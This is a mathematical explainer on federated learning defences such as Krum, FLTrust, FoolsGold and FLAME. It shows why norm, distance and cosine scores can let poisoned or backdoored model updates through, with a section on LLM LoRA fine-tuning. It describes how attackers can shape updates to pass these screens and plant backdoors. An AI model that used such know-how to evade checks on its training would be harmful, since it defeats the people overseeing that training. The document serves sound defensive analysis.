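# Why distance and similarity scores can miss poisoned model updates

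## How model updates are scored before they are combined

Federated learning trains one neural network on data that never leave their owners. Phones, hospitals or companies each train a copy of the network on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They focused on phones because what people type and photograph is good training material, and much of it is private. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), by 2020 Google was using the method for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard, WeBank for predicting credit risk, and a group of more than ten drug companies for drug discovery.

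The server has no access to the participants' data, so it cannot check whether they trained honestly on it. It receives only a very long list of numbers from each participant. Many systems therefore reduce each list to a single score, which determines how much the list can influence the shared model.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list $w$ of $d$ numbers. Participant $i$ adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on the participant's own examples, and ends with a new list $w_i$. The model update is the difference, $u_i = w_i - w$. It is a vector with $d$ coordinates, and each coordinate is the change that local training made to one parameter.

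The server receives $n$ updates and combines them into one using an aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used an average weighted by each participant's number of training examples. The server adds the result to $w$, and the next round begins. The number of parameters, $d$, was 199,210 and 1,663,370 in two of the networks McMahan and colleagues used for reading handwritten digits, and it can run into the billions for today's language models.

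In federated learning, participants' data normally differ. One person's messages, for example, do not resemble those of the whole population. (The literature calls such data "non-IID", meaning not drawn independently from one common distribution.) Benign updates, those from honest training, therefore differ from each other to some degree, and *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that their directions diverge as the participants' data become less alike. A server that treats such differences as a sign of attack will sometimes penalize an honest participant with unusual data.

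### What a poisoned update can do

A plain average gives no protection against poisoned updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single hostile participant can make the result equal any vector. A participant who knows the other terms in the sum can choose their own term to produce whatever total they want. "Byzantine" refers to participants that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction.

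Some attackers send poisoned updates to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. Others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird and is otherwise as accurate as before. Testing the model on ordinary images would expose an attack on overall accuracy but not this backdoor.

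An attack can also target a single class. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding the images of one digit, and added two attackers who held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The set-up favoured the attackers, because there were two of them and only one honest participant held any 1s. The model also had only one layer. Still, the result shows that an overall accuracy figure can reflect little of the damage.

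Any scoring scheme also requires the server to read each update separately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that federated learning often uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, because a single update can leak information about the data behind it. The server cannot score individual updates when this protocol is used in its ordinary form. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that it is switched off.

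### Norm, distance and cosine

Three scores do most of the work. The norm of an update is its length,

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2}.$$

The Euclidean distance between an update $u$ and a reference $r$, the vector to which the server compares it, is the length of their difference, $\|u - r\|$. The cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, r) = \frac{u_1 r_1 + u_2 r_2 + \dots + u_d r_d}{\|u\|\,\|r\|},$$

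which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a toy model has three parameters, with an update $u = (2, 3, 6)$ and a reference $r = (1, 2, 2)$. The norm of $u$ is $\sqrt{4 + 9 + 36} = 7$, and the norm of $r$ is 3. Their difference is $(1, 1, 4)$, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{18}$, about 4.24. The coordinate products sum to $2 + 6 + 12 = 20$, so the cosine is $20/21$, about 0.952, or an angle of roughly 18 degrees. The update looks very good by cosine but poor by distance, since its distance from $r$ is greater than the norm of $r$. Halving every coordinate of $u$ reduces the distance to about 1.12 and leaves the cosine unchanged.

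*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) sorts 24 defences by the scores they use. Seventeen use cosine similarity, seven use Euclidean distance and six use the norm; some use more than one. Each score reduces the $d$ numbers in an update to one, so very different updates can receive the same score.

### What the score is measured against, and what follows from it

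Interpreting a cosine of 0.952 requires knowing what the update was compared with. The server may make its own reference by training on a small set of examples it knows to be clean. It may also compare the updates with each other in pairs, or first summarise them, for instance by taking the median of each coordinate separately. Another possible reference is the current shared model, which is used by AFA, a scheme described in the survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021). The server may also use past updates. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the latest update from every participant seen so far and compares newcomers with the median of that collection.

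Comparing updates with each other usually requires most of them to be benign, because otherwise the honest updates look like the outliers. Comparing them with a trusted reference avoids this requirement but needs clean data that resemble the participants' data. In *FL-OA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider such data hard to get in practice, since privacy rules keep the server from collecting them. They instead have an outside auditor who already has suitable data evaluate the updates.

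After scoring the updates, the server can apply a threshold, rejecting every update whose score is beyond a fixed value. Ranking keeps only the best-scoring update or the best few, regardless of their absolute scores. Clustering finds a large group of mutually similar updates and drops the rest. Weighting gives updates with better scores more influence and rejects none outright, except by assigning a weight of zero. The attacker's task depends on the method. A poisoned update needs only an acceptable score to pass a threshold, but it has to score better than benign updates to be kept by a ranking.

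### Whole models or only their changes

The server can score either the update $u_i$ or the participant's whole finished model, $w + u_i$, and papers are often unclear about which.

For Euclidean distance between participants this makes no difference. Subtract one finished model from another and the shared starting point $w$ cancels. For the cosine it makes an enormous difference. Suppose $w$ has length 100, and two participants make changes of length 1 in exactly opposite directions, both at right angles to $w$. The cosine between the changes is −1. The cosine between the whole models is

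$$\frac{100^2 - 1}{100^2 + 1} = \frac{9999}{10001} \approx 0.9998.$$

If the two participants had agreed perfectly, the cosine between their models would have been 1. Total opposition and total agreement differ by only 0.0002 here because nearly all of each vector is the starting model that both participants received from the server. Real benign changes fall well between these extremes. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports experiments in which the average cosine between participants' changes fell close to zero after a few rounds of federated averaging. If those changes were small compared with the starting model, the cosine between the whole models would still have been close to 1.

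Cao and colleagues remark in a footnote that sending local models is algorithmically equivalent to sending updates. This is true of what is sent, since the server knows $w$ and can subtract it, but the equivalence does not extend to a cosine that the server computes before subtracting. The definitions in Wang and colleagues apply to whole local models, AFA compares each whole model with the shared one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered detectors of the same kind. Anyone applying a result about one kind of cosine to a server that computes the other has to check that the result still holds.

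### Four rules

**Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses distance and a ranking. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are attackers. For each update it finds the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \|u_i - u_j\|^2 .$$

The server uses the update with the lowest sum as the combined update for the round and discards the others. With ten participants and $f = 2$, each score is a sum over six neighbours. The score counts only near neighbours because otherwise some colluding attackers could move the centre of all the updates away from the benign ones, while another submitted an update at that centre and was selected. The convergence proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows three attackers among ten, and assumes that the benign updates are independent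 draws from one distribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that federated learning violates this assumption by design. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), who gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, write in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners often prefer it for its better results.

**FLTrust** starts from a trusted reference. The operator collects a clean dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples, and in every round the server trains on it just as a participant would, which yields its own update $u_0$. It computes the cosine $c_i$ between each received update and $u_0$, and sets negative values to zero. It also rescales every update to the length of $u_0$. The combined update is the weighted average

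$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\dfrac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i}{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)} .$$

If the toy reference $(1, 2, 2)$ were the server's own update, then $(2, 3, 6)$ would shrink from length 7 to length 3 and enter the average with a weight of 0.952. The rescaling also lengthens very short updates, which Cao and colleagues defend on the ground that short updates more often come from benign participants. Dividing by the total weight means that only the relative size of the cosines matters. If the benign updates all have a cosine of 0.1 to the reference, an attacker who reaches 0.2 gets twice the weight of any of them.

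Unlike most defences, **FoolsGold**, from Fung and colleagues, treats similarity between updates as suspicious. It is designed to counter an attacker who joins under many identities. These identities share one goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than those of honest participants, whose data differ. The server adds up each participant's updates over all past rounds and computes the cosine between every pair of sums. It can restrict the comparison to parameters in the network's last layer that matter for the output. The higher a participant's highest cosine, the more influence they lose, though the server reduces the penalty for a participant who merely happens to resemble a more suspicious one. Fung and colleagues preferred the cosine to distance because an attacker can change an update's length freely, whereas changing its direction makes the attack less effective.

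A final step pushes the weights towards 0 and 1. With the setting used in the paper's experiments, and ignoring a rescaling that gives the least suspicious participant full weight, participants whose highest cosine similarity is above about 0.62 get no weight, and those below about 0.38 keep full weight. In one test, the method blocked an attack by 990 false identities against ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, so the paper recommends combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum.

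FLAME (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is a defense against backdoors. The server computes the cosine between every pair of local models and runs a clustering algorithm that must find one group containing more than half of the participants. It rejects every model outside that group. It then measures the length of the change from the shared model for every participant, including those rejected, and takes the median. It scales any remaining change longer than the median down to that length and leaves shorter ones as they are. Finally, it averages the remaining models and adds random noise in proportion to the median length. Nguyen and colleagues do not expect the clustering to catch everything, because an attacker can control both the angle and the length of a poisoned model. They rely on clustering to remove the most deviant models, and on the scaling and noise to weaken the effect of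 the rest.

FLAME also blurs the difference between updates and whole models. It describes cosines between "model updates", but its printed algorithm computes them between whole local models and uses the changes only for their lengths. FLAME argues that scaling up an update cannot alter the cosine. That is true for the change taken by itself, but scaling does alter the cosine of the whole model. In the example with a starting model of length 100, making the change ten times as long increases the angle between the whole model and the starting model from 0.57 to 5.7 degrees. Whole-model cosines fall in a narrow range, but clustering them can still be useful because the algorithm sets its scale from how densely the values lie. A fixed cut-off at 0.9 would let practically everything through.

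FLTrust and FoolsGold treat the toy pair's cosine similarity of 0.952 in opposite ways. FLTrust gives an update that similar to the trusted update nearly the highest possible weight. FoolsGold would normally remove all influence from two participants whose histories were that similar. Neither rule is mistaken. Shi and colleagues observe in their survey that hostile updates may lie scattered far from the benign ones or may be almost identical to each other, and each rule targets one of these patterns. An attacker whose updates fit the other pattern can get past the rule more easily.

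### The same scores in 2026

These are old rules by the standards of the field, but researchers still build on them. *PRoVeFL* (2026) takes Krum and FLTrust as two of its three representative robust schemes, and *FoggyTrust* (2026) is built around FLTrust's cosine weights. Zhang and colleagues keep the trusted reference and the equal lengths, though their auditor compares only selected parameters. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), from October, joins cosine and length in one formula,

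$$\frac{1 + c}{2}\cdot e^{-\max(0,\; q - 1.5)},$$

where $c$ is the cosine to the coordinate-wise median and $q$ is the update's length divided by the median length. If $(1, 2, 2)$ were the median update and 3 the median length, the toy update would score 0.42, most of the loss coming from its length. An update at right angles to the median, which FLTrust's rule would exclude, scores 0.5 here if its length is ordinary. The formula is only one part of that system's trust score, which also draws on how useful each update proves on validation data.

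The scores are now also used when participants adapt a large pretrained language model together. Participants usually freeze the model's original parameters and train a small addition to them, most often by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of a full table of changes to a layer, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is the change. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of rank 8 hold 65,536 numbers in total, while the full table would hold about 16.8 million.

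Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe the screens that federated fine-tuning systems commonly use. The server rejects an update if its Euclidean distance from the combined update exceeds a threshold. It also flags an update if the sum of its cosine similarities to the other updates is too high, which can indicate coordination.

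Before scoring an update, Cai and colleagues multiply the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ in each layer and concatenate the products into one vector. Scoring $A$ and $B$ directly would give different results, because doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ changes both matrices but not the model's behaviour. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates, and replaces them with a classifier trained to tell benign updates from malicious ones.

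## Exact geometry: different updates with the same distance and cosine

The toy update $(2, 3, 6)$ and the vector $(2, 6, 3)$ both have norm 7, a distance of $\sqrt{18}$ from the reference $r = (1, 2, 2)$ and a cosine of 20/21 with it. Swapping the last two coordinates changes none of these scores because $r$ has the same value in both places. A server therefore can't use the three scores to tell the updates apart, even though they are as far from each other as either is from $r$.

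A level set is the set of all vectors that get the same score. On a map, a contour line is a level set of height. Every point on the line has the same height, so height alone is not enough to locate a point on it. The level sets of norm, distance and cosine have simple shapes, which determine exactly how different two updates with equal scores can be.

### Spheres and cones

All updates with the same norm form a sphere around the zero vector, and all updates at the same distance from $r$ form a sphere around $r$. If updates have $d$ coordinates, each sphere has dimension $d - 1$. For example, the surface of a ball in three-dimensional space has dimension 2, since a point on it can move north–south or east–west.

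Updates with the same cosine to $r$ form a cone with its tip at the zero vector and its axis along $r$. Like the spheres, the cone has dimension $d - 1$, but it extends to infinity because lengthening an update doesn't change its cosine.

To see what remains when the norm and the cosine are both given, split the update into a part along $r$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$u = \|u\|\left(c\,\hat r + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;p\right).$$

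Here $c$ is the cosine, $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and $p$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to $r$. The two scores determine everything in this formula except $p$. In the plane, $p$ can point to one side of $r$ or the other, so exactly two updates share both scores. In three dimensions, $p$ can point anywhere around a circle. In $d$ dimensions, $p$ ranges over a sphere of dimension $d - 2$, and the updates that share both scores form a sphere of the same dimension with radius $\|u\|\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. The toy update and its double lie almost opposite each other on a circle of radius 2.13.

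### Why the third score adds almost nothing

The law of cosines, applied to the triangle with corners at zero, $u$ and $r$, links the three scores:

$$\|u - r\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|r\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|r\|\,c.$$

The server knows $r$, so it can compute the distance from the norm and cosine, or the cosine from the norm and distance. Distance and cosine don't always determine the norm, because the equation is quadratic in $\|u\|$ and can have two positive solutions when the distance is less than the length of $r$. For example, if $r$ has length 5, updates of lengths 3 and 5 with a cosine of 0.8 are both at distance $\sqrt{10}$ from it. Since any two of the scores otherwise determine the third, a defence that checks all three against one reference gains very little over one that checks two.

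When all vectors have length 1, the law of cosines becomes $c = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - r\|^2$, so distance and cosine determine each other. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, uses this identity to dismiss as a myth the popular claim that cosine is better suited than distance to high-dimensional data. The identity also applies to FLTrust, which rescales each update to the length of the server's own update $u_0$. A rescaled update with cosine $c$ lies $\|u_0\|\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ from $u_0$. FLTrust gives weight only to updates with positive cosines, so every update it uses lies within $1.42\|u_0\|$ of $u_0$.

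The cosine alone does not limit an update's norm, and it sets only a minimum for the distance. The distance $D$ alone gives more information when it is shorter than $\|r\|$. The norm must then lie between $\|r\| - D$ and $\|r\| + D$, and the cosine must be at least $\sqrt{1 - D^2/\|r\|^2}$. For example, if $D$ is half of $\|r\|$, the cosine is at least 0.866.

Distance no longer restricts an update's direction once $D$ exceeds $\|r\|$, because the sphere around $r$ then encloses the zero vector and has points in every direction. A server may have to set its threshold that high to accept benign updates, which are nearly at right angles to each other in some training runs. Two benign updates of equal length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart. If one of them is the reference, a threshold that admits the other also admits an update pointing opposite to the reference, provided its length is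 at most 0.41 times the reference's.

### Counting the free dimensions

Fixing the norm and cosine leaves $d - 2$ dimensions free, and the same count works for other scores. Suppose the server computes $k$ scores, each of which varies smoothly with the update. A small move perpendicular to a score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, leaves that score unchanged to first order. The moves perpendicular to all $k$ gradients form a space of at least $d - k$ dimensions. If the gradients are linearly independent, then by the implicit function theorem there is a curved surface of dimension $d - k$ through the update on which all $k$ scores stay exactly constant.

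The count can fail at extreme score values. For example, only one vector has distance 0 from the reference, and the vectors with cosine 1 form a single ray. If the scores are sufficiently smooth, the combinations of score values where the count fails have zero total volume.

Using more scores does little to change these numbers. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, describe a defence called MESAS that uses six:

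- the cosine
- the Euclidean distance
- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the smallest non-zero change
- the largest change

The number of increases is a whole number, so it normally stays constant under small changes to the update and removes no dimensions. Each of the other five scores removes at most one. In the larger of the two digit-reading networks mentioned earlier, which has 1,663,370 parameters, that leaves at least 1,663,365 dimensions. MESAS can also compute its scores for each layer separately, which would give 66 numbers in all for a ten-layer network. Comparing an update with 99 other participants' updates by distance gives 99 numbers and still leaves more than 1.66 million dimensions.

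A threshold restricts updates even less than an exact score does, because it only requires the score to be within a range. The updates that satisfy it usually fill a region with all $d$ dimensions.

Different updates can share the same scores even if the scores are continuous but not smooth. For any $k$ continuous scores with $k < d$, and at any distance $\rho$ from the reference $r$, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that there are two updates in opposite directions from the reference, $r + v$ and $r - v$, with identical values on all $k$ scores. No set of a few dozen continuous scores can therefore tell all updates apart. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find $v$, and it doesn't imply that either update is harmful.

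### How far apart two updates with equal scores can be

In a small example, two updates again deviate from a reference in opposite directions. Take $r = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, $x = (2, 0, 1, 1)$ and $y = (0, 2, 1, 1)$. Both $x$ and $y$ have norm $\sqrt 6$, lie $\sqrt 2$ from $r$, and have a cosine of $4/(2\sqrt 6)$, about 0.816, with $r$. Their difference is $(2, -2, 0, 0)$, so they are $2\sqrt 2$ apart, the maximum for two points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt 2$. Relative to $r$, $x$ raises the first parameter by 1 and lowers the second by 1, while $y$ does the reverse.

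The cosine between $x$ and $y$ is only 1/3, much lower than the 0.816 that each has to $r$. The lowest value it could have follows from the formula for $u$ above. Scale two updates with cosine $c$ to length 1, and write $p$ and $q$ for their parts at right angles to $r$, each also of length 1. The cosine between the updates is

$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,(p \cdot q).$$

The product $p \cdot q$ is lowest, at −1, when $p$ and $q$ point in opposite directions. The lowest possible cosine is therefore $c^2 - (1 - c^2) = 2c^2 - 1$. Equivalently, two updates on opposite sides of $r$, each at an angle $\theta$ from it, are $2\theta$ apart. In the example, this minimum is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so $x$ and $y$ are as dissimilar in direction as their scores allow.

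| Cosine of each update to the reference | Angle to the reference | Lowest cosine between the two updates | Greatest distance between them, if both have length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | −0.02 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 60° | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | −0.98 | 1.99 |

The bound also limits how much accepted updates can differ from each other. If a server accepts every update with a cosine of at least $c$, and $c$ is not negative, the cosine between any two accepted updates is at least $2c^2 - 1$. If $c$ is below about 0.707, two accepted updates can be more than 90 degrees apart and partly cancel each other. FLTrust can accept two updates that point in almost opposite directions.

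Schubert's inequality covers the case of unequal cosines. If $x$ has cosine $a$ to the reference and $y$ has cosine $b$, the cosine between them is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}.$$

Cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 thus give a lower bound of only 0.07. When both cosines are 0.5, the bound is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, not 0 as Schubert states.

These are extreme cases. In high dimensions, random choices of $p$ and $q$ are nearly at right angles, so two updates drawn at random from the same cone would usually have a cosine near $c^2$. An attacker, however, can choose $p$ deliberately.

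If the server computes cosines between whole models, even a very high threshold admits a wide range of changes. In the earlier example, the starting model $w$ has length 100 and the benign changes have length 1. A change at right angles to $w$ can be almost 4.5 long before the cosine between the finished model and $w$ drops below 0.999. A threshold of 0.999 would therefore admit changes more than four times as long as the benign ones, in any direction at right angles to $w$, including the direction opposite to the benign changes.

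### One large change or many small ones

Distance also doesn't show how a difference is spread across the coordinates. Changing each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 moves an update by $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0001} = 1$, the same distance as changing a single coordinate by 1.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that in high dimensions, the distance between two vectors doesn't show whether they differ a little on every coordinate or a lot on only one. In the paper's experiments, honest participants' updates differed a little on each coordinate. These small differences produce a distance that grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. In the network with 1,663,370 parameters, typical differences of 0.01 would produce a distance of about 12.9. An attacker could put that entire distance into one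 coordinate, changing it by about 1,290 times the normal amount without being any further away than an honest participant.

The largest single change, one of the scores in MESAS, would distinguish the two cases. Used alone, however, it can miss a large change spread across many coordinates. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that an attacker can change every coordinate by as much as the largest benign difference. If that limit is 1 and the update has 10,000 coordinates, its length can reach 100.

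The harm from one large change depends on which parameter changes. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reported an extreme case in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with about 13 billion parameters. Resetting one parameter in the first layer to its initial value raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.9 to 83,224. Multiplying the same parameter by 10 raised it to 4,363.

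More recent work found similar parameters in other models, but also limits to the phenomenon. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few previously identified weights to zero. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and about 4,400 in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's accuracy on four-choice questions changed much less, falling from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect.

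The size of a parameter's change is also a poor guide to its importance. When Subramanian and colleagues froze the 1,000 positions where a LoRA update had been largest, OLMo-1B still reached about 63% accuracy, the same as before. These experiments used finished models and ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacker, but they show that parameters can differ enormously in importance. Euclidean distance counts a given change the same wherever it occurs.

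### What the existence theorem proves

Wang and colleagues named this problem the "curse" of similarity. Given a benign local model $w_i$, a reference model $w_r$ and a range of acceptable scores, the curse is that an attacker can construct a poisoned model whose score against $w_r$ falls within the range but whose parameters differ significantly from those of $w_i$. Their definition does not quantify "significantly".

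Their existence theorem states that the attacker can always obtain such a stealthy model by multiplying each parameter of $w_i$ by its own positive factor, where the factors are not all 1. For example, the factors 1, 2 and ½ turn $(2, 3, 6)$ into $(2, 6, 3)$. The short proof uses the fact that norm, distance and cosine all involve squares of the factors, so the equation that sets a model's score to a given value has many solutions. The attacker needs only one in which some factor differs from 1.

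As written, the argument has a gap. If the model must lie at distance 0 from $w_i$ and no parameter is zero, setting every factor to 1 is the only solution. The gap closes if the server accepts a range of scores and the score of $w_i$ falls inside it, since slightly different factors then give a slightly different score that is still acceptable. But this proves only that a second model exists, and it might differ from the first only in the ninth decimal place. The geometry of level sets gives a stronger result because it determines how far apart vectors with the same score can be. It also covers more vectors, since positive factors cannot change a parameter's sign or make a zero parameter nonzero, whereas a level set can include vectors with any signs.

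The attacker in this theorem does not know the reference and uses their own benign model, $w_i$, in its place. Schubert's inequality gives a lower bound on the poisoned model's cosine to the reference. If the poisoned model has a cosine of 0.9 to $w_i$, and $w_i$ has a cosine of 0.9 to the reference, then the poisoned model's cosine to the reference is guaranteed only to be at least 0.62.

The theorem proves that other vectors have the same score, but not that any of them is harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stealthy model's effectiveness "cannot be guaranteed", so they optimise the attack and test it in experiments. They measure the difference between two models by adding up the absolute differences between their parameters, but a large total doesn't necessarily mean that the models behave differently. For example, reordering the hidden units of a simple feed-forward network,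 along with their connections, can change most of the parameter vector without changing the function the network computes.

Any claim about harm has to refer to a loss, the quantity that measures a model's errors on some set of inputs. Let $g$ be the gradient of a loss at the current model. To first order, adding $u$ to the model changes the loss by $g \cdot u$. Substituting the formula for $u$ gives

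$$g \cdot u = \|u\|\left(c\; g \cdot \hat r + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;\, g \cdot p\right).$$

The first term is the same for every update with a given norm and cosine. If the server computed $r$ by taking one gradient step on this same loss, then $r$ points along $-g$ and the second term is zero. Short updates with equal scores then change the loss by the same amount, to first order.

The loss on other inputs, such as those that trigger a backdoor, has a different gradient $h$. The component of $h$ perpendicular to $r$, $h_\perp$, may be large. Two updates with the same norm and cosine can differ in their effect on that loss by up to $2\|u\|\sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\|h_\perp\|$. An update can therefore score well against a reference computed from ordinary data, improve the model on such data, and still plant a backdoor.

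### What a small distance guarantees

The fact that very different updates can be equally far from the reference does not make distance useless. If the distance is small, none of them can do much damage. The standard result is a lemma in *Convex Optimization* (2014), and despite the title it does not require the loss to be convex. Let $\|g\|$ be the steepness of the loss at the reference model, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (a limit on curvature). After a move of length $t$ the steepness is at most $\|g\| + Lt$. Adding this up along a path of length $\rho$ shows that the loss changes by at most

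$$\|g\|\,\rho + \frac{L\rho^2}{2}.$$

With $\|g\| = 2$ and $L = 10$, a move of 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.25, and a move of 0.01 by at most 0.0205. These limits are the same for any direction and any number of coordinates. If a model has a parameter as sensitive as those in the OLMo models, $\|g\|$ or $L$ is large.

The limit applies to any loss, including the loss on backdoor inputs. But the server does not know those inputs, so it cannot compute the steepness or curvature for them. Many networks also use units such as ReLU, whose output has a kink where the gradient can jump. When it does, no finite $L$ is strictly correct.

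Cosine alone gives no such limit. Suppose a model has one parameter $z$, a loss of $z^2$ and a starting value of $z = 1$. A benign update of −1 brings the loss to 0. An update of −100 has a cosine of exactly 1 with the benign update but raises the loss to 9,801. Defences that use cosine therefore also need to control length, as FLTrust and FLAME do.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for how much protection a distance limit offers in practice. The paper studies Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the model, in which every parameter receives random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a benchmark score runs from 0 to 1, changing the parameters by a distance $\rho$ lowers the smoothed model's expected score by at most $\rho/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$,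 however sensitive the original model is. With $\sigma = 0.003$, the value the paper uses for safety, this bound is no longer useful once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.0075, because it then exceeds 1, the largest possible drop. A sharper version of the bound guarantees that an expected score of 0.9 stays above 0.61 after a change of 0.003, but only above 0.02 after a change of 0.01.

Random moves do far less damage than the guarantee allows for. Noise of 0.003 per parameter adds up to a total length of about 251, at which the model's expected safety score was still at least 0.9 and its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The model can therefore move about 25,000 times as far in a typical direction, with only this much damage, as the 0.01 that Chen and colleagues give as the edge of the guaranteed region. When they searched for the worst direction, all the capabilities they tested collapsed at the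 smallest step they tried.

Actual fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The developer's long-context version of the model is at a distance of 152 from the original. Two runs on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, moved the model by 3.14 and 0.25, depending on the learning rate. Ten steps of training on harmful examples moved it by 0.071, and Chen and colleagues found that safety collapses quickly in that direction while other abilities remain. All of these moves are outside the guaranteed region, so none contradicts the theorem. But a distance threshold wide enough to accept even the smaller Alpaca update would also accept the harmful one.

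That comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of distance, because the harmful run used the lowest learning rate and very few steps. Chen and colleagues also computed one gradient from examples of code with hidden security flaws and another from examples of safe code, then moved the model the same distances in each direction. Safety broke down at a much shorter distance in the first direction. Performance on a test of general knowledge held up over similar distances in both.

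## Probability: how scores bunch together as the number of parameters grows

To set a threshold, a server needs to know what scores benign updates usually get. Working this out takes probability theory and an assumption about how benign updates vary, because geometry alone covers every possible vector, however unlikely. If the coordinates of benign updates vary independently, nearly all of the updates get almost the same score. This effect, called concentration, gets stronger as the number of parameters grows.

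A distance or cosine score that adds up a million coordinates can hide a deviation that is obvious in one direction, but it is very sensitive to deviations that are large in total. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) describe distance concentration as one aspect of the "curse of dimensionality", a loose name for the difficulties of working with very long vectors. Papers on federated learning often attribute attacks missed by distance or cosine to this curse in general, which is a broader claim than the mathematics supports.

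### Lengths, distances and angles of random updates

Suppose every benign update in a round is a common mean plus noise, and the noise in each of the $d$ coordinates is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Real updates are more complicated, but most arguments about high dimension start from this case.

The squared distance of an update from the mean is the sum of $d$ squared noise values. Each squared value averages $\sigma^2$. The fourth power of a Gaussian value averages $3\sigma^4$, so each squared value has a variance of $3\sigma^4 - \sigma^4 = 2\sigma^4$. Variances of independent terms add, which gives the sum

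$$\text{mean } d\sigma^2, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma^2\sqrt{2d}.$$

The mean grows with $d$ and the standard deviation only with $\sqrt d$, so the spread relative to the mean is $\sqrt{2/d}$. The distance itself is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. A small change in a square $x^2$ is $2x$ times the change in $x$, so the standard deviation of the distance is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}}{2\sigma\sqrt d} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71\,\sigma,$$

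whatever the value of $d$. With a million parameters, benign updates lie about $1{,}000\sigma$ from their mean, give or take $0.7\sigma$. Any two of them lie about $1{,}414\sigma$ apart, give or take $1\sigma$.

Cosines bunch together too. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so its cosine to any fixed vector behaves like the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore averages 0 and has a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.001 for a million parameters.

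A cosine close to 0 can still be a strong signal. If the common mean has length $100\sigma$, two benign updates have an average cosine of about $10{,}000/1{,}010{,}000 \approx 0.0099$, which is about ten standard deviations above the average for unrelated updates.

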